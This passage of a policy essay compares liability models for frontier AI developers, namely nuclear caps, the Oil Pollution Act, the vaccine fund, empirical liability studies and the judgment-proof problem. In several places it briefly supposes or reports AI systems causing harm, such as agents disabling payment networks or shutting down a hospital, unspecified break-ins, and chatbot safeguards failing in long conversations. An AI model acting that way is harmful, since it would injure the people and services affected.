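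In a separate lawsuit, 48 shareholders sued former TEPCO executives on the company's behalf. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company ¥13.32 trillion for failing to prepare for a tsunami, as Fortune (2022) reported. The four could have paid no more than a tiny fraction of that. In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the award, which AFP's *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses* (2025) describes as probably the largest ever in a Japanese civil lawsuit. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) explains that the case centred on a 2002 government earthquake assessment, which implied that a tsunami of up to 15.6 metres was possible. The High Court held that the executives could not have foreseen the 2011 tsunami. The shareholders planned to appeal to the Supreme Court, which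 had cleared two of the four of criminal charges that March, according to CNIC's *News Watch*.

Hamabe, in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, asks how much liability directors should bear for accidents that are extremely unlikely but extremely damaging. Under current Japanese law, TEPCO owes trillions of yen whether or not anyone was careless, while the people who decided against stronger tsunami defences owe nothing unless a court finds them at fault. Strict liability for AI developers would leave the same gap between a company and its executives, who would be affected only through the value of their shares, their jobs and their reputations.

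Japan's experience also suggests that unlimited liability depends partly on a promise of state support. Few governments could let the company that supplies Tokyo's electricity collapse. Whether they would rescue an AI developer may depend on how easily its customers could switch to a competitor. A developer that expects a rescue because the economy depends on its models will worry less about unlimited damages.

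### Oil spills and the cap that did not protect BP

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which makes a "responsible party" strictly liable for a spill. For an offshore well, the responsible party is the company that leases the area from the government. A responsible party can escape liability only if the sole cause of the spill was an act of God, an act of war, or the act of a third party, other than a contractor, that it had taken due care to guard against.

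The responsible party must pay for the whole cleanup and compensate people for their losses. The Act's coverage of lost income is unusually generous. Unlike the businesses near the Los Angeles gas leak, a fisherman can claim the profits he lost when oil killed fish he didn't own.

Oil spill victims first claim compensation from the responsible party. If it doesn't settle within 90 days, they can sue or file a claim with the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, whose money comes mainly from a tax on each barrel of oil. In 2010 the fund could pay up to $1 billion for a single spill, and it can try to recover its payments from the responsible party.

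The Act caps an offshore operator's liability for damages other than cleanup. The cap was $75 million in 2010, and the government raised it to about $168 million in 2023. An operator loses this protection if the spill resulted from its gross negligence or wilful misconduct, or if it or a contractor broke a federal safety rule. The cap also doesn't apply if the operator fails to report the spill or to cooperate with the cleanup.

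In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. BP's costs eventually reached about $65 billion, more than 800 times the cap, for several reasons:

- The cap didn't cover the cleanup, which cost BP about $14 billion.
- It didn't cover fines either. BP paid $4 billion in a criminal case and $5.5 billion in civil penalties under the Clean Water Act.
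- BP gave up the cap. Under pressure from President Obama it agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims, and it later told the court that it would not rely on the limit.
- It would probably have lost the cap anyway. In 2014 a federal judge found that BP had been grossly negligent.

Victims were fortunate that the well belonged to BP, which could sell tens of billions of dollars of assets and stay in business. A small driller with the same well would have gone bankrupt within weeks. The Act never required an offshore operator to show that it could pay more than $150 million.

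A legislature could copy the cap and its exceptions for AI. A developer would be strictly liable up to a fixed sum, and anyone who proved gross negligence or a broken safety rule could recover the rest. Careful developers could then predict the most they would owe, and the cap would not protect reckless ones. But for harm above the cap, this amounts to a negligence rule, with the same weak incentive for safety research. The exception for broken rules would also do little until regulators had written substantive safety rules.

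Compensation for lost income is harder to copy. In 2012 BP expected a settlement with Gulf businesses and residents to cost $7.8 billion, but it paid much more. It complained in court that some of the money was going to businesses whose losses had nothing to do with the spill. The problem would be worse if an AI agent disabled a payment network, because the affected businesses could be anywhere. Investigators can also trace an oil slick to a well and measure how much oil came out, but an attack with a downloadable model may leave no source to trace and no comparable quantity to measure.

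### The vaccine fund

The 1986 vaccine law dealt with the opposite problem from Deepwater Horizon. Lawsuits had become so costly that Congress feared the country would run out of vaccines. Parents were suing the makers of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which they blamed for seizures and brain damage. According to the US Supreme Court, there were nine such suits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers left the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

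The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act moved most of these claims away from the manufacturers. A family now goes through the following steps:

1. The family files a claim against the federal health department, not the manufacturer, in a special federal court.
2. If the injury appears on an official table and began within the listed time after the vaccination, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise the family must prove causation, but it never has to prove carelessness or a defect.
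3. The fund pays medical costs and lost earnings, up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death. It usually pays the family's lawyers even if the claim fails.
4. A family that rejects the decision can still sue the manufacturer, but on few grounds.

A tax on each vaccine dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, finances the fund, which has paid out more than $5 billion. Manufacturers remain liable for production mistakes, such as a contaminated batch. But in 2011 the Supreme Court held that families cannot sue over a vaccine's design, even if a safer one was available.

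Financing vaccine compensation through a tax sacrifices deterrence, because the tax depends only on how many doses a company sells. Suppose two companies each sell 10 million doses a year of a vaccine against the same disease, and each pays $7.5 million in tax. One vaccine seriously injures two children a year and the other injures eight, and each injury costs $1 million. The second company could match the first by spending $1 million a year on a better design, which would prevent $6 million of harm. Under strict liability the company would save that $6 million, but under the fund it saves nothing.

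The judges disagreed about how much this matters. The majority thought that federal regulators, who license each vaccine and monitor its side effects, could take the place of lawsuits. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that nobody would be left to make manufacturers update their designs. A tax that varied with each vaccine's safety record would have met part of her objection.

A fund like this would be a poor substitute for developers' liability, because the conditions that justified it are missing. AI companies are not abandoning the market over lawsuits, and the United States does not require AI models to be licensed as vaccines are. Nobody could write a reliable table of injuries for AI, as officials can for the known injuries from a vaccine, because AI's abilities surprise even its developers.

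The public also has a strong interest in vaccination, because each vaccinated child helps protect others. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, doubts that taxpayers should backstop private technological risk when the public benefit is less clear.

But a fund could usefully supplement liability. It could pay victims of an AI attack who could not win in court because nobody could identify the model involved. The vaccine law also sets a useful minimum condition for granting any immunity. Congress took away most claims against manufacturers only after giving victims another way to get paid, whereas the Illinois immunity bill would take away claims without creating a fund.

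### Whether to cap a developer's liability

Trout (2024) makes the fullest case for copying the nuclear model in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. He proposes making developers of frontier models strictly liable to third parties for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Nobody else would be liable for these events. The law would cap developers' liability and require them to carry insurance.

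Trout gives several arguments for a cap:

- A cap well above the developer's assets, with insurance to match, would make more money available to victims than unlimited liability that the developer could not pay.
- Without a cap, insurers would charge so much for such a large and uncertain risk that developers could not afford the cover.
- Beyond some point, more liability buys no more safety. Trout suggests that a cap far above $200 billion would lead developers to do less, not to take more care.
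- AI may bring large benefits to people who never pay for it, which is a reason to keep premiums affordable.

The case for exclusive liability is similar. If only the developer can be sued, insurers don't risk paying for several defendants over the same accident, so they can offer more cover. There would also be less litigation over who was responsible.

Weil rejects the nuclear model. He was replying to van der Merwe and colleagues, who had suggested Price-Anderson as a possible guide, but his objection applies equally to Trout. A cap leaves the public to bear any harm above it, which for frontier AI is the harm that matters most. He thinks this may be tolerable for nuclear power because regulators know how to make reactors safe, whereas no set of rules could make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. He therefore argues that developers or their private insurers should bear the risk of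 a catastrophe. In his view, Price-Anderson makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims rather than prevent harm.

The two proposals have more in common than this suggests, because Weil also wants compulsory insurance. An example shows where they differ. A developer has $100 billion in assets, and its model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. A $120 million precaution would halve that chance, and the reduction would be worth $500 million to society. The insurer can measure the risk and adjusts the premium to match.

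| Rule | Most that the developer and its insurer can pay | What the precaution saves them | Does the developer pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, no insurance | $100 billion | $50 million | No |
| $200 billion cap, fully insured | $200 billion | $100 million | No |
| No cap, $200 billion of insurance | $300 billion | $150 million | Yes |

A high liability cap with insurance is better than unlimited liability without it, as Trout argues. Unlimited liability with insurance is better still, as Weil argues, because the developer's own assets remain at stake after the insurance runs out. A cap is therefore worth accepting only if insurers would otherwise refuse cover.

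After nearly 70 years of experience with reactors, private insurers provide $500 million of cover per nuclear site, a four-hundredth of the $200 billion in the example. Most of the $200 billion would have to come from other sources, such as the government or pooled payments by developers. Trout expects the government to deal with risks that private insurers cannot take. Requiring only private insurance would produce a result much closer to the first row of the table than to the other two.

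Trout's claim that more liability would only reduce activity is a weak argument for a cap, because limiting dangerous activity is the main advantage of strict liability over negligence. Weil's contrast with nuclear power also has a gap, because nobody had decades of evidence about reactor safety in 1957 either. But that shows only that Congress gambled on nuclear power, where the worst case was an accident that could make a region uninhabitable.

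Nuclear law places exclusive liability on the company that runs the reactor, not the one that designed it. After Fukushima, Japanese courts rejected a suit against General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi for that reason. A developer that runs its model on its own servers resembles both the designer and the operator, so making it liable fits the precedent. The precedent is harder to apply when a developer publishes its model's weights, because the developer is then more like the designer, and the closest match for the operator is whoever runs the copy, who may be impossible to find.

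Even for hosted models, making the developer exclusively liable would protect an electricity company from liability if it disabled every safeguard before letting an agent run its grid. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), whose author works for a company that insures AI, finds that exclusive or no-fault liability fits best with using insurers to make developers safer. A narrower version could keep that benefit by making the developer pay victims first and then letting it recover money from a deployer that had been grossly careless. Similarly, under the Oil Pollution Act, BP had to pay the victims of its spill but could still seek money from the other companies involved.

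## Whether liability has made companies safer in practice

When the law changes for some companies and not for others, economists can test whether liability makes companies safer. Such tests are rare, and they are hard to interpret because accidents rise and fall for many reasons and legislatures often toughen the law when accidents are already rising. A reviewer for Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss new scholarship, wrote that the answer was still "maddeningly inconclusive" after four decades.

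### Toxic chemicals and oil wells

A worker who breathes in a carcinogen may not fall ill for 20 years, and by then the employer may have closed. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) argued that the prospect of claims for such delayed harm gives a wealthy company a reason to hand its most dangerous work to small firms. They studied which industries small US firms entered between 1967 and 1980, and linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to a substantial change in how fast small corporations entered risky industries.

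However, they counted new firms, not accidents or contracts. Higher liability can also make room in a market for small firms that are able to pay damages, so their result doesn't prove that companies were trying to escape liability.

The case of the pesticide Kepone shows how little a small firm may have to lose. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) recounts how Allied Chemical handed production in 1973 to Life Sciences Products, a company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Fumes from the plant sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The US Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth only $32 by then and never paid.

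Alberini and Austin studied whether strict liability reduced chemical spills. Federal law already made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up the worst sites, but the rule for other sites varied by state. In 1987, 27 states used strict liability, and by 1995, 40 did. The rest required proof of negligence. The researchers compared injuries from spills in the two groups over those nine years.

In an initial comparison, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as similar states without it. Accounting for permanent differences between states reduced the gap to about 40%.

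This is probably because states with many spills were more inclined to adopt strict liability. Alberini and Austin therefore estimated how likely each state was to have the rule in a given year, based on its past spills, industries, politics and other features, and used that estimate instead of whether the state actually had the rule. Measured this way, strict liability roughly halved the number of injuries.

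A result that changes from doubling injuries to halving them is weak support for either conclusion. The estimate also relied partly on past injuries, which probably help predict later injuries regardless of the law. Within the strict liability states, injuries fell by about 10% over five years, but that figure doesn't account for nationwide trends.

The data also contain a hint of the behaviour that Ringleb and Wiggins described. Under strict liability, injuries rose with the number of small manufacturing plants in a state, whereas under negligence they rose with the number of large ones. Small firms may have taken over the riskier work. A later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* adds that the number of small firms did not necessarily grow.

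The most convincing evidence comes from Texas, where a small oil company could once abandon a leaking well, go bankrupt and leave the state with the bill. A law passed in June 2001 required every operator to buy a bond, a guarantee that pays if the operator doesn't. The rule applied to each operator from its next annual licence renewal, starting in March 2002. Because the state had assigned the renewal months, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) could measure the rule's effects by comparing operators that already needed a bond with similar ones that didn't yet.

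Many small operators left the industry. The table gives the share of operators that left in each year, as Boomhower estimated it.

| Size of operator | Year before the rule | Year it took effect | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

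The smallest fifth of operators each took in less than about $27,000 a year, so one expensive well could ruin them. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based premiums on an operator's finances and safety record, and the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the market. Most of their production moved to larger companies with better records.

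Environmental outcomes improved substantially. Departing operators left 65% fewer orphan wells (wells with no owner to seal them) per site they had run. Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas) fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison.

The blowout figures are the least certain, because they cover the whole state and can't be matched to particular companies. More importantly for AI, the Texas law made operators able to pay what they already owed, but didn't change the standard of liability. The study is therefore strong evidence for compulsory insurance, but not for choosing strict liability over negligence.

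Bonds have not stopped companies from passing on their liabilities. Sealing an old oil or gas well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) tracked hundreds of thousands of wells in Texas, California, Colorado and Pennsylvania from 1992 to 2023. Idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed five years later than those that hadn't, according to NBER's summary of the research, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Wells that went to small firms were especially likely to stay unsealed.

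Some of these sales happen because a small firm with low costs can keep an old well profitable for longer. But the 5-point gap is among wells that had already stopped producing. Their owners probably sold partly to avoid the cost of sealing them, though the researchers cannot observe why any particular owner sold.

### Small aircraft

Making a manufacturer pay can also make its customers less careful, which is called moral hazard. By 1994, the American manufacturers Cessna and Beech had stopped making small planes and Piper had gone bankrupt, partly because people could sue over planes that were decades old. Congress then exempted manufacturers from claims over small aircraft more than 18 years old.

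Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the 18-year limit to isolate the effect of pilots' and owners' behaviour on accidents. A manufacturer can do little to change a plane it sold 18 years ago, so a sudden change in accidents at that age should come from the people who fly and maintain the plane.

Aviation accidents became about 13.6% less likely after plane owners lost the right to sue, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok's own summary of the research. Owners retired old planes and flew less at night, and pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

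It may seem odd that pilots would wear seat belts because they had lost the right to sue. The result also depends on the method, since a rougher comparison in the 2008 version by Helland and Tabarrok gave a fall of 38%. Even if the lower figure is right, it doesn't show that manufacturers' liability was useless, because the researchers held the design of the planes constant and so could not measure whether the threat of lawsuits had made those designs safer.

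Liability may also have kept older, less safe planes in use by making new ones more expensive. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that the industry's liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They attribute a 90% fall in sales of new planes to this rise, and estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to homebuilt planes, which crash more often. The deep recession of the early 1980s may explain part of the fall in sales.

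### Research and new products

There is some evidence that liability discourages innovation, but less than business groups often claim. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared American manufacturers' liability costs with their research spending. At the average company, liability costs raised research spending relative to company size by 15%. Low and moderate liability costs increased research spending, while very high ones reduced it.

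One explanation is that companies were paying for research into safer designs. But Viscusi and Moore compared different companies in a single period, so the causation could partly run the other way, because inventive companies may sell newer products that attract more lawsuits. Higher research spending also doesn't necessarily mean safer products.

Medical implants are the clearest case of liability driving useful products away. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt after its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic and had far more money. Suppliers began to withdraw from the implant business altogether, even from products that had caused no trouble.

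*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, leaving out the jaw and breast implants that were the subject of the lawsuits. Patents for the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to those for other devices. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which had better access to other suppliers. This makes it less likely that patents fell simply because patients had lost interest in implants.

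DuPont's own research didn't suffer, because implants were a tiny part of its business. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers that had no part in designing or making an implant, and patenting gradually recovered about four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they did not subtract the value of any injuries avoided.

The same economists reached a more favourable result in a study of lawsuits against medical device makers. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024; journal version 2026) covers 45 leading companies from 1995 to 2020. During a major lawsuit, the sued company was about 40% less likely to seek approval for new devices of the same type. The drop among its competitors was about half as large. The companies' other products were unaffected, and new devices returned soon after the case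 ended.

Devices that the companies introduced during and after the lawsuits had fewer reports of deaths and injuries, which suggests they were safer. But Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients had used each device. There might have been fewer reports because fewer patients used the devices, or because doctors avoided using them on their sickest patients. The companies also filed more safety patents while the lawsuits lasted, which supports the explanation that the devices were safer.

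Lawsuits can delay safety improvements too. Lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during a case, because the victim's lawyers may use the change as evidence that the old design was defective. The average case lasted about seven years, so the delay could be long.

### Hospitals

Medical malpractice is a useful comparison because hospitals keep detailed records of what goes wrong. Between 2003 and 2005, five American states capped the damages that patients could recover for pain and suffering and similar harms. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) compared hospitals in those states with hospitals in states that did not. Preventable injuries to patients became more common after the caps, so the threat of larger damages had probably been making hospitals more careful.

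Frakes and Jena, in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found a weaker effect. Using hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008, they concluded that liability improves care modestly at most. Their result is compatible with Zabinski and Black's if liability prevents some kinds of mistake but has little effect on general quality. However, Zabinski and Black had only five states to work with, and those states may have differed from the others in ways that also affected patients.

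### Why the results differ so much

Liability seems to work best when the company that has to pay can reduce the danger and can't easily avoid paying. In Texas, the bond rule stopped operators from leaving without paying, and insurers charged risky operators more. Doctors can usually prevent some mistakes too, but malpractice insurance often costs a careful doctor about as much as a careless one in the same specialty, which may be why liability has a smaller effect in hospitals.

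DuPont was in nearly the opposite position. It did not design the jaw implants, so it could do little to make them safer, and it earned too little from implants to justify the risk of being sued. Leaving the market made sense for DuPont, even though it was bad for patients. A device maker that depends on hip implants for its income has much more reason to fix them.

These studies give little help in choosing between strict liability and negligence. Only Alberini and Austin compare the two rules directly, and their results vary with the statistical method. The medical malpractice studies examine a negligence system, and the studies of aircraft and implants compare more liability with less. Shavell's argument that strict liability restrains activity and rewards new safety research still rests mainly on theory.

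### What carries over to AI developers

A frontier developer, unlike a tiny Texas driller, is too rich to escape ordinary damages through bankruptcy. It also could not easily hand its most dangerous work to a company worth $32, because training a frontier model costs too much. But it could leave risky uses of a finished model to small firms, as Allied Chemical did with Kepone. A start-up might rent a model by the hour, run thousands of agents on it, and have no money to pay damages if one of them shuts down a hospital. A rule that makes the original developer liable, like the one in the ARCH Act, would remove much of the advantage of this arrangement.

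That rule would bring back the problem of the implants. Galasso and Luo mention AI as a field in which large suppliers of general-purpose inputs might refuse to serve risky customers, especially start-ups that may go bankrupt. A developer held liable for everything hospitals do with its model could forbid them to use it. How likely this is depends on how much it earns from hospitals and whether it can make the model safer for them. Unlike DuPont, a developer can retrain its product and monitor its use, which is a reason to expect more safety work and fewer withdrawals.

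The aircraft studies point to another risk. If liability made new AI models much more expensive, some customers would keep using older ones or switch to free models they run themselves, much as some pilots bought homebuilt planes. Whether that would be dangerous depends on the model. An old model may have weaker safeguards, but it is less capable of doing serious harm.

AI develops faster than any industry in these studies. The average medical device case takes seven years. Seven years before December 2026, OpenAI's best public model was GPT-2, which often lost track of its subject after a few paragraphs. A verdict about today's models may come after everyone has stopped using them. Trout also thinks the race for market share distorts developers' research priorities, and a distant verdict would do little to correct that.

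Lawsuits also depend on victims finding out what happened. For two decades the US Food and Drug Administration kept some reports of device problems in a database that the public couldn't see. Galasso and Luo found that public reports made lawsuits more likely, but hidden ones didn't. Victims of AI can be just as unaware of what happened, as Anthropic's break-ins showed. Developers that voluntarily report such incidents make themselves easier to sue, so liability without compulsory reporting could encourage them not to report.

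The hardest problem in judging whether liability makes AI companies safer is that there is no record of AI catastrophes to study. By contrast, Texas insurers could look up a driller's past violations, and chemical spills hurt enough people each year for researchers to compare states. If liability cut the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%, the improvement would be enormously valuable, but the record would most likely show no catastrophe either way. Fewer routine hacks would be encouraging, but a company could prevent those and still neglect a rarer and much worse danger.

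### What AI companies changed after being sued

Some AI companies have changed their products soon after being sued. When Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 over her son's death, the company announced new protections for minors within days, including a message that directs users who mention self-harm to a suicide prevention line. A year later it said it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, although such conversations were its main product.

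On the day in August 2025 that Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company publicly acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. About five weeks later it introduced parental controls, which let parents limit when a teenager can use ChatGPT and can alert them to signs of acute distress.

The timing makes it likely that the lawsuits influenced the companies, but they were not the only pressure. Before Character Technologies announced its age restriction, the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into chatbots and children, and senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. OpenAI had announced related changes, such as reminders to take a break, about three weeks before the Raines sued. Both companies also faced bad publicity, some of it from the lawsuits.

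Meta restricted how its chatbots talk to teenagers in August 2025 and announced parental controls that October. It did so after a Reuters investigation and a Senate inquiry into its chatbots, not after a lawsuit over a death. This suggests OpenAI and Character Technologies might have made similar changes without being sued, though perhaps later. Boomhower was able to separate the causes in Texas, but researchers cannot do so here because there are so few companies and all of them were under pressure at once.

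Even so, the chatbot companies acted much faster than the makers of medical devices. Software is easier to change than an artificial hip, and a company with millions of teenage users risks another death each week it waits. It is harder to tell whether the changes worked, because outsiders can't see how often dangerous conversations now end differently.

The July break-in also led to changes before any court was involved. OpenAI disclosed it about two months before the first lawsuit, and Anthropic searched its own test records after a competitor's accident rather than after a claim against itself. Concern about future claims may have influenced both companies, but so may concern about regulators, customers and further break-ins.

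The clearest link between a lawsuit and an AI safeguard comes from a dispute over song lyrics. Music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023 because its model, Claude, could reproduce their lyrics. By January 2025 Anthropic had filters to prevent this, and that month a judge approved an agreement that legally required the company to keep them and apply them to new models.

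## When the damage is more than the company can pay

The AI companies that changed their products after being sued could afford to lose those cases. Liability puts much less pressure on a company that could never pay for the harm it might cause. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, uses the term for anyone who cannot pay a court's award in full, including those who can pay part of it.

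### What the company stands to lose

Under strict liability, a developer that can pay for any accident minimises x + p(x)H, its spending on safety plus the expected harm. A developer with assets of A can't lose more than A, so it minimises x + p(x) × min(A, H), where min(A, H) is the smaller of its assets and the harm. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will be as careful as if the harm would be $30,000.

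Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The public's expected loss is $1 billion, but the developer's is $20 million. A safeguard that halved the risk would be worth $500 million to the public, but the developer would pay no more than $10 million for it. The developer would also launch the model if it expected to earn $50 million from it, even though the expected harm is 20 times as large.

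The developer has no reason to make a huge accident smaller, either. Weil points out in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that once the damages exceed a company's assets and insurance, any further harm costs it nothing. Suppose an emergency shutdown system would not prevent the accident but would limit the damage to $50 billion. The system would reduce the public's expected loss by $950 million but save the developer nothing, because $50 billion would still bankrupt it.

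Shavell found that a shortage of assets weakens strict liability more than negligence, because reasonable care removes a developer's liability under negligence but only makes it less likely under strict liability. The table shows what happens if the safeguard costs $15 million and halves the risk, and courts treat it as reasonable care.

| Developer's assets | What the safeguard saves it under strict liability | What the safeguard saves it under negligence | When it buys the safeguard |
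|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $5 million | $10 million | Never |
| $20 billion | $10 million | $20 million | Only under negligence |
| $40 billion | $20 million | $40 million | Under either rule |

This is a real advantage of negligence, though it does nothing about activity levels.

Shavell's model treats care as an effort that leaves the company's assets untouched. In 1990 the economist Randolph Beard considered care that costs money, and found that a company with few assets may sometimes spend more on it, even too much. Victims can no longer collect the money spent on safety. If an accident bankrupts the company, it loses everything whether or not it spent that money, so it pays for safety only when there is no accident. If the company has assets A, spends x on safety and faces a probability p(x) of such an accident, its expected cost is x + p(x)(A − x), and each dollar of safety costs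 it only 1 − p(x) dollars on average.

If an accident has a 40% chance of happening, a dollar of safety costs the company 60 cents. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it costs 99.9 cents. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) notes that this discount matters less when harm is less likely. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) found that when care costs money, a judgment-proof company takes more care under strict liability than under negligence, which reverses Shavell's ranking. But at a risk of 1 in 1,000, the discount is far too small to change any of the developer's choices in the table.

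### Shareholders, lenders and the hope of a rescue

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but victims can't take their houses. This makes it easier to raise money for new companies, but it also means the owners keep all the profit if a gamble succeeds and bear only part of the loss if it fails.

A company can also reduce the assets that victims can reach. It can put its riskiest work in a subsidiary that owns very little, or pay out its profits as dividends. It can also borrow against its property, which gives the lender the right to be paid from that property before the victims are. If a developer owns $30 billion of data centres and has borrowed $25 billion against them, at most $5 billion of their value is left for the victims and other creditors.

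The hope of a government rescue weakens the incentive further. If the developer worth $20 billion thinks it has an even chance of a rescue that would save its owners' whole investment, its expected loss falls from $20 million to $10 million. Trout thinks a company can hope for a rescue only if the disaster is large enough to force the government to act and the industry is too important to lose. In his view, AI already meets the first condition and increasingly meets the second.

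A government can help the company without bailing it out. If it treats the injured and repairs the power grid without billing the company, it pays costs that the company would otherwise owe. It may also offer the company contracts or cheap loans afterwards. Trout's brief look at Deepwater Horizon suggests that such help was limited in that case, and he adds that public anger after an AI disaster could make a rescue less likely.

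### How much AI companies could pay

In December 2025, Trout examined whether frontier developers could pay $20 billion in damages. He chose that figure because he thinks it is the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, seem to be in the low billions, but a company can combine several of them.

Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. He thought a bill of that size could easily bankrupt many of the start-ups. He found OpenAI and Anthropic harder to judge, because they might be able to raise the money if the accident didn't frighten off their investors. He used valuations of $300 billion for OpenAI and about $60 billion for Anthropic.

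Both companies have become much richer since then. Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026 (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion, and had positive cash flow in the first half of the year. It could therefore pay $20 billion six times over. However, Mowshowitz also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If Anthropic went bankrupt, those suppliers would probably compete with the victims for whatever was left.

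OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). But it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (Dina, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026), so it depends more on investors than Anthropic does. It reportedly raised $11 billion in its latest fundraising, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). At that valuation it could raise $20 billion by selling 1.6% of itself, although after a disaster there might be no buyers at that price.

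A $20 billion accident would probably not bankrupt either company today. Neither could pay for a $1 trillion accident; Anthropic's cash would cover only 13% of it. The damage could be even greater. Experts warn that AI could help someone start another pandemic, and *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States alone about $16 trillion.

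The owners can lose more than victims can collect, though. If a catastrophe destroyed OpenAI, victims might find little to seize, but the owners would lose the full $1.25 trillion. With a risk of 1 in 1,000, the owners' expected loss is $1.25 billion, more than the public's expected loss of $1 billion from a $1 trillion accident. In theory, the owners already have enough at stake to want the right amount of care, at least if they don't expect a rescue.

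But the same valuation also gives OpenAI a reason to hurry. Investors value the company so highly because they expect it to win a large share of a huge market. Suppose a safety delay made it 1 percentage point more likely that a competitor would take that market and make OpenAI worthless. The delay would cost the owners $12.5 billion on average, ten times their expected loss from the catastrophe.

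Trout likewise thinks the race for market share distorts the largest developers' decisions at least as much as their inability to pay does. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to hold $80 billion in cash in case of an accident. This seems right for companies worth a trillion dollars, but less convincing for a small start-up that runs agents on somebody else's model.

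### Putting more money at stake

A legislature could let only companies with a minimum amount of assets develop dangerous models. This would keep out the companies with the least to lose, but it would not make the others any more careful. Shavell (2005) also shows that the best minimum is always below the full harm. A company whose assets fall just short of the harm already has nearly the right incentives, so keeping it out would prevent very little harm and lose whatever useful work it does. A $1 trillion minimum for AI would exclude almost every developer.

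Another option is to let victims collect from the developer's parent company or investors, which courts now allow only in exceptional cases. Shavell (1986) expects this to reduce risk to the extent that those parties have money and can control what the company does. Alphabet has money and controls its subsidiary Google DeepMind, while a pension fund that owns 0.1% of a developer has money but hardly any control over it.

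If shareholders had to pay in proportion to their holdings, an investor with 1% of a company that left $1 trillion in damages unpaid would owe $10 billion. Large investors would then have a strong reason to ask about safety before buying, but also a reason to sell their shares to people with few assets, who couldn't pay the damages either.

The law could also put victims ahead of secured lenders in bankruptcy. Lenders would then want to know how dangerous a developer's models were before financing its data centres. They would also charge more interest, which would leave the developer with less of its own money at stake and might make it less careful in other ways.

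### Why insurance would have to be compulsory

A company has little reason to insure itself against damages it could never pay. If the man with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of his premium would pay for losses his victims would otherwise have borne. The developer worth $20 billion would pay a fair premium of $1 billion for full cover to avoid its own expected loss of $20 million. Shavell (1986) shows that a judgment-proof company that cares only about its average profit will buy no cover.

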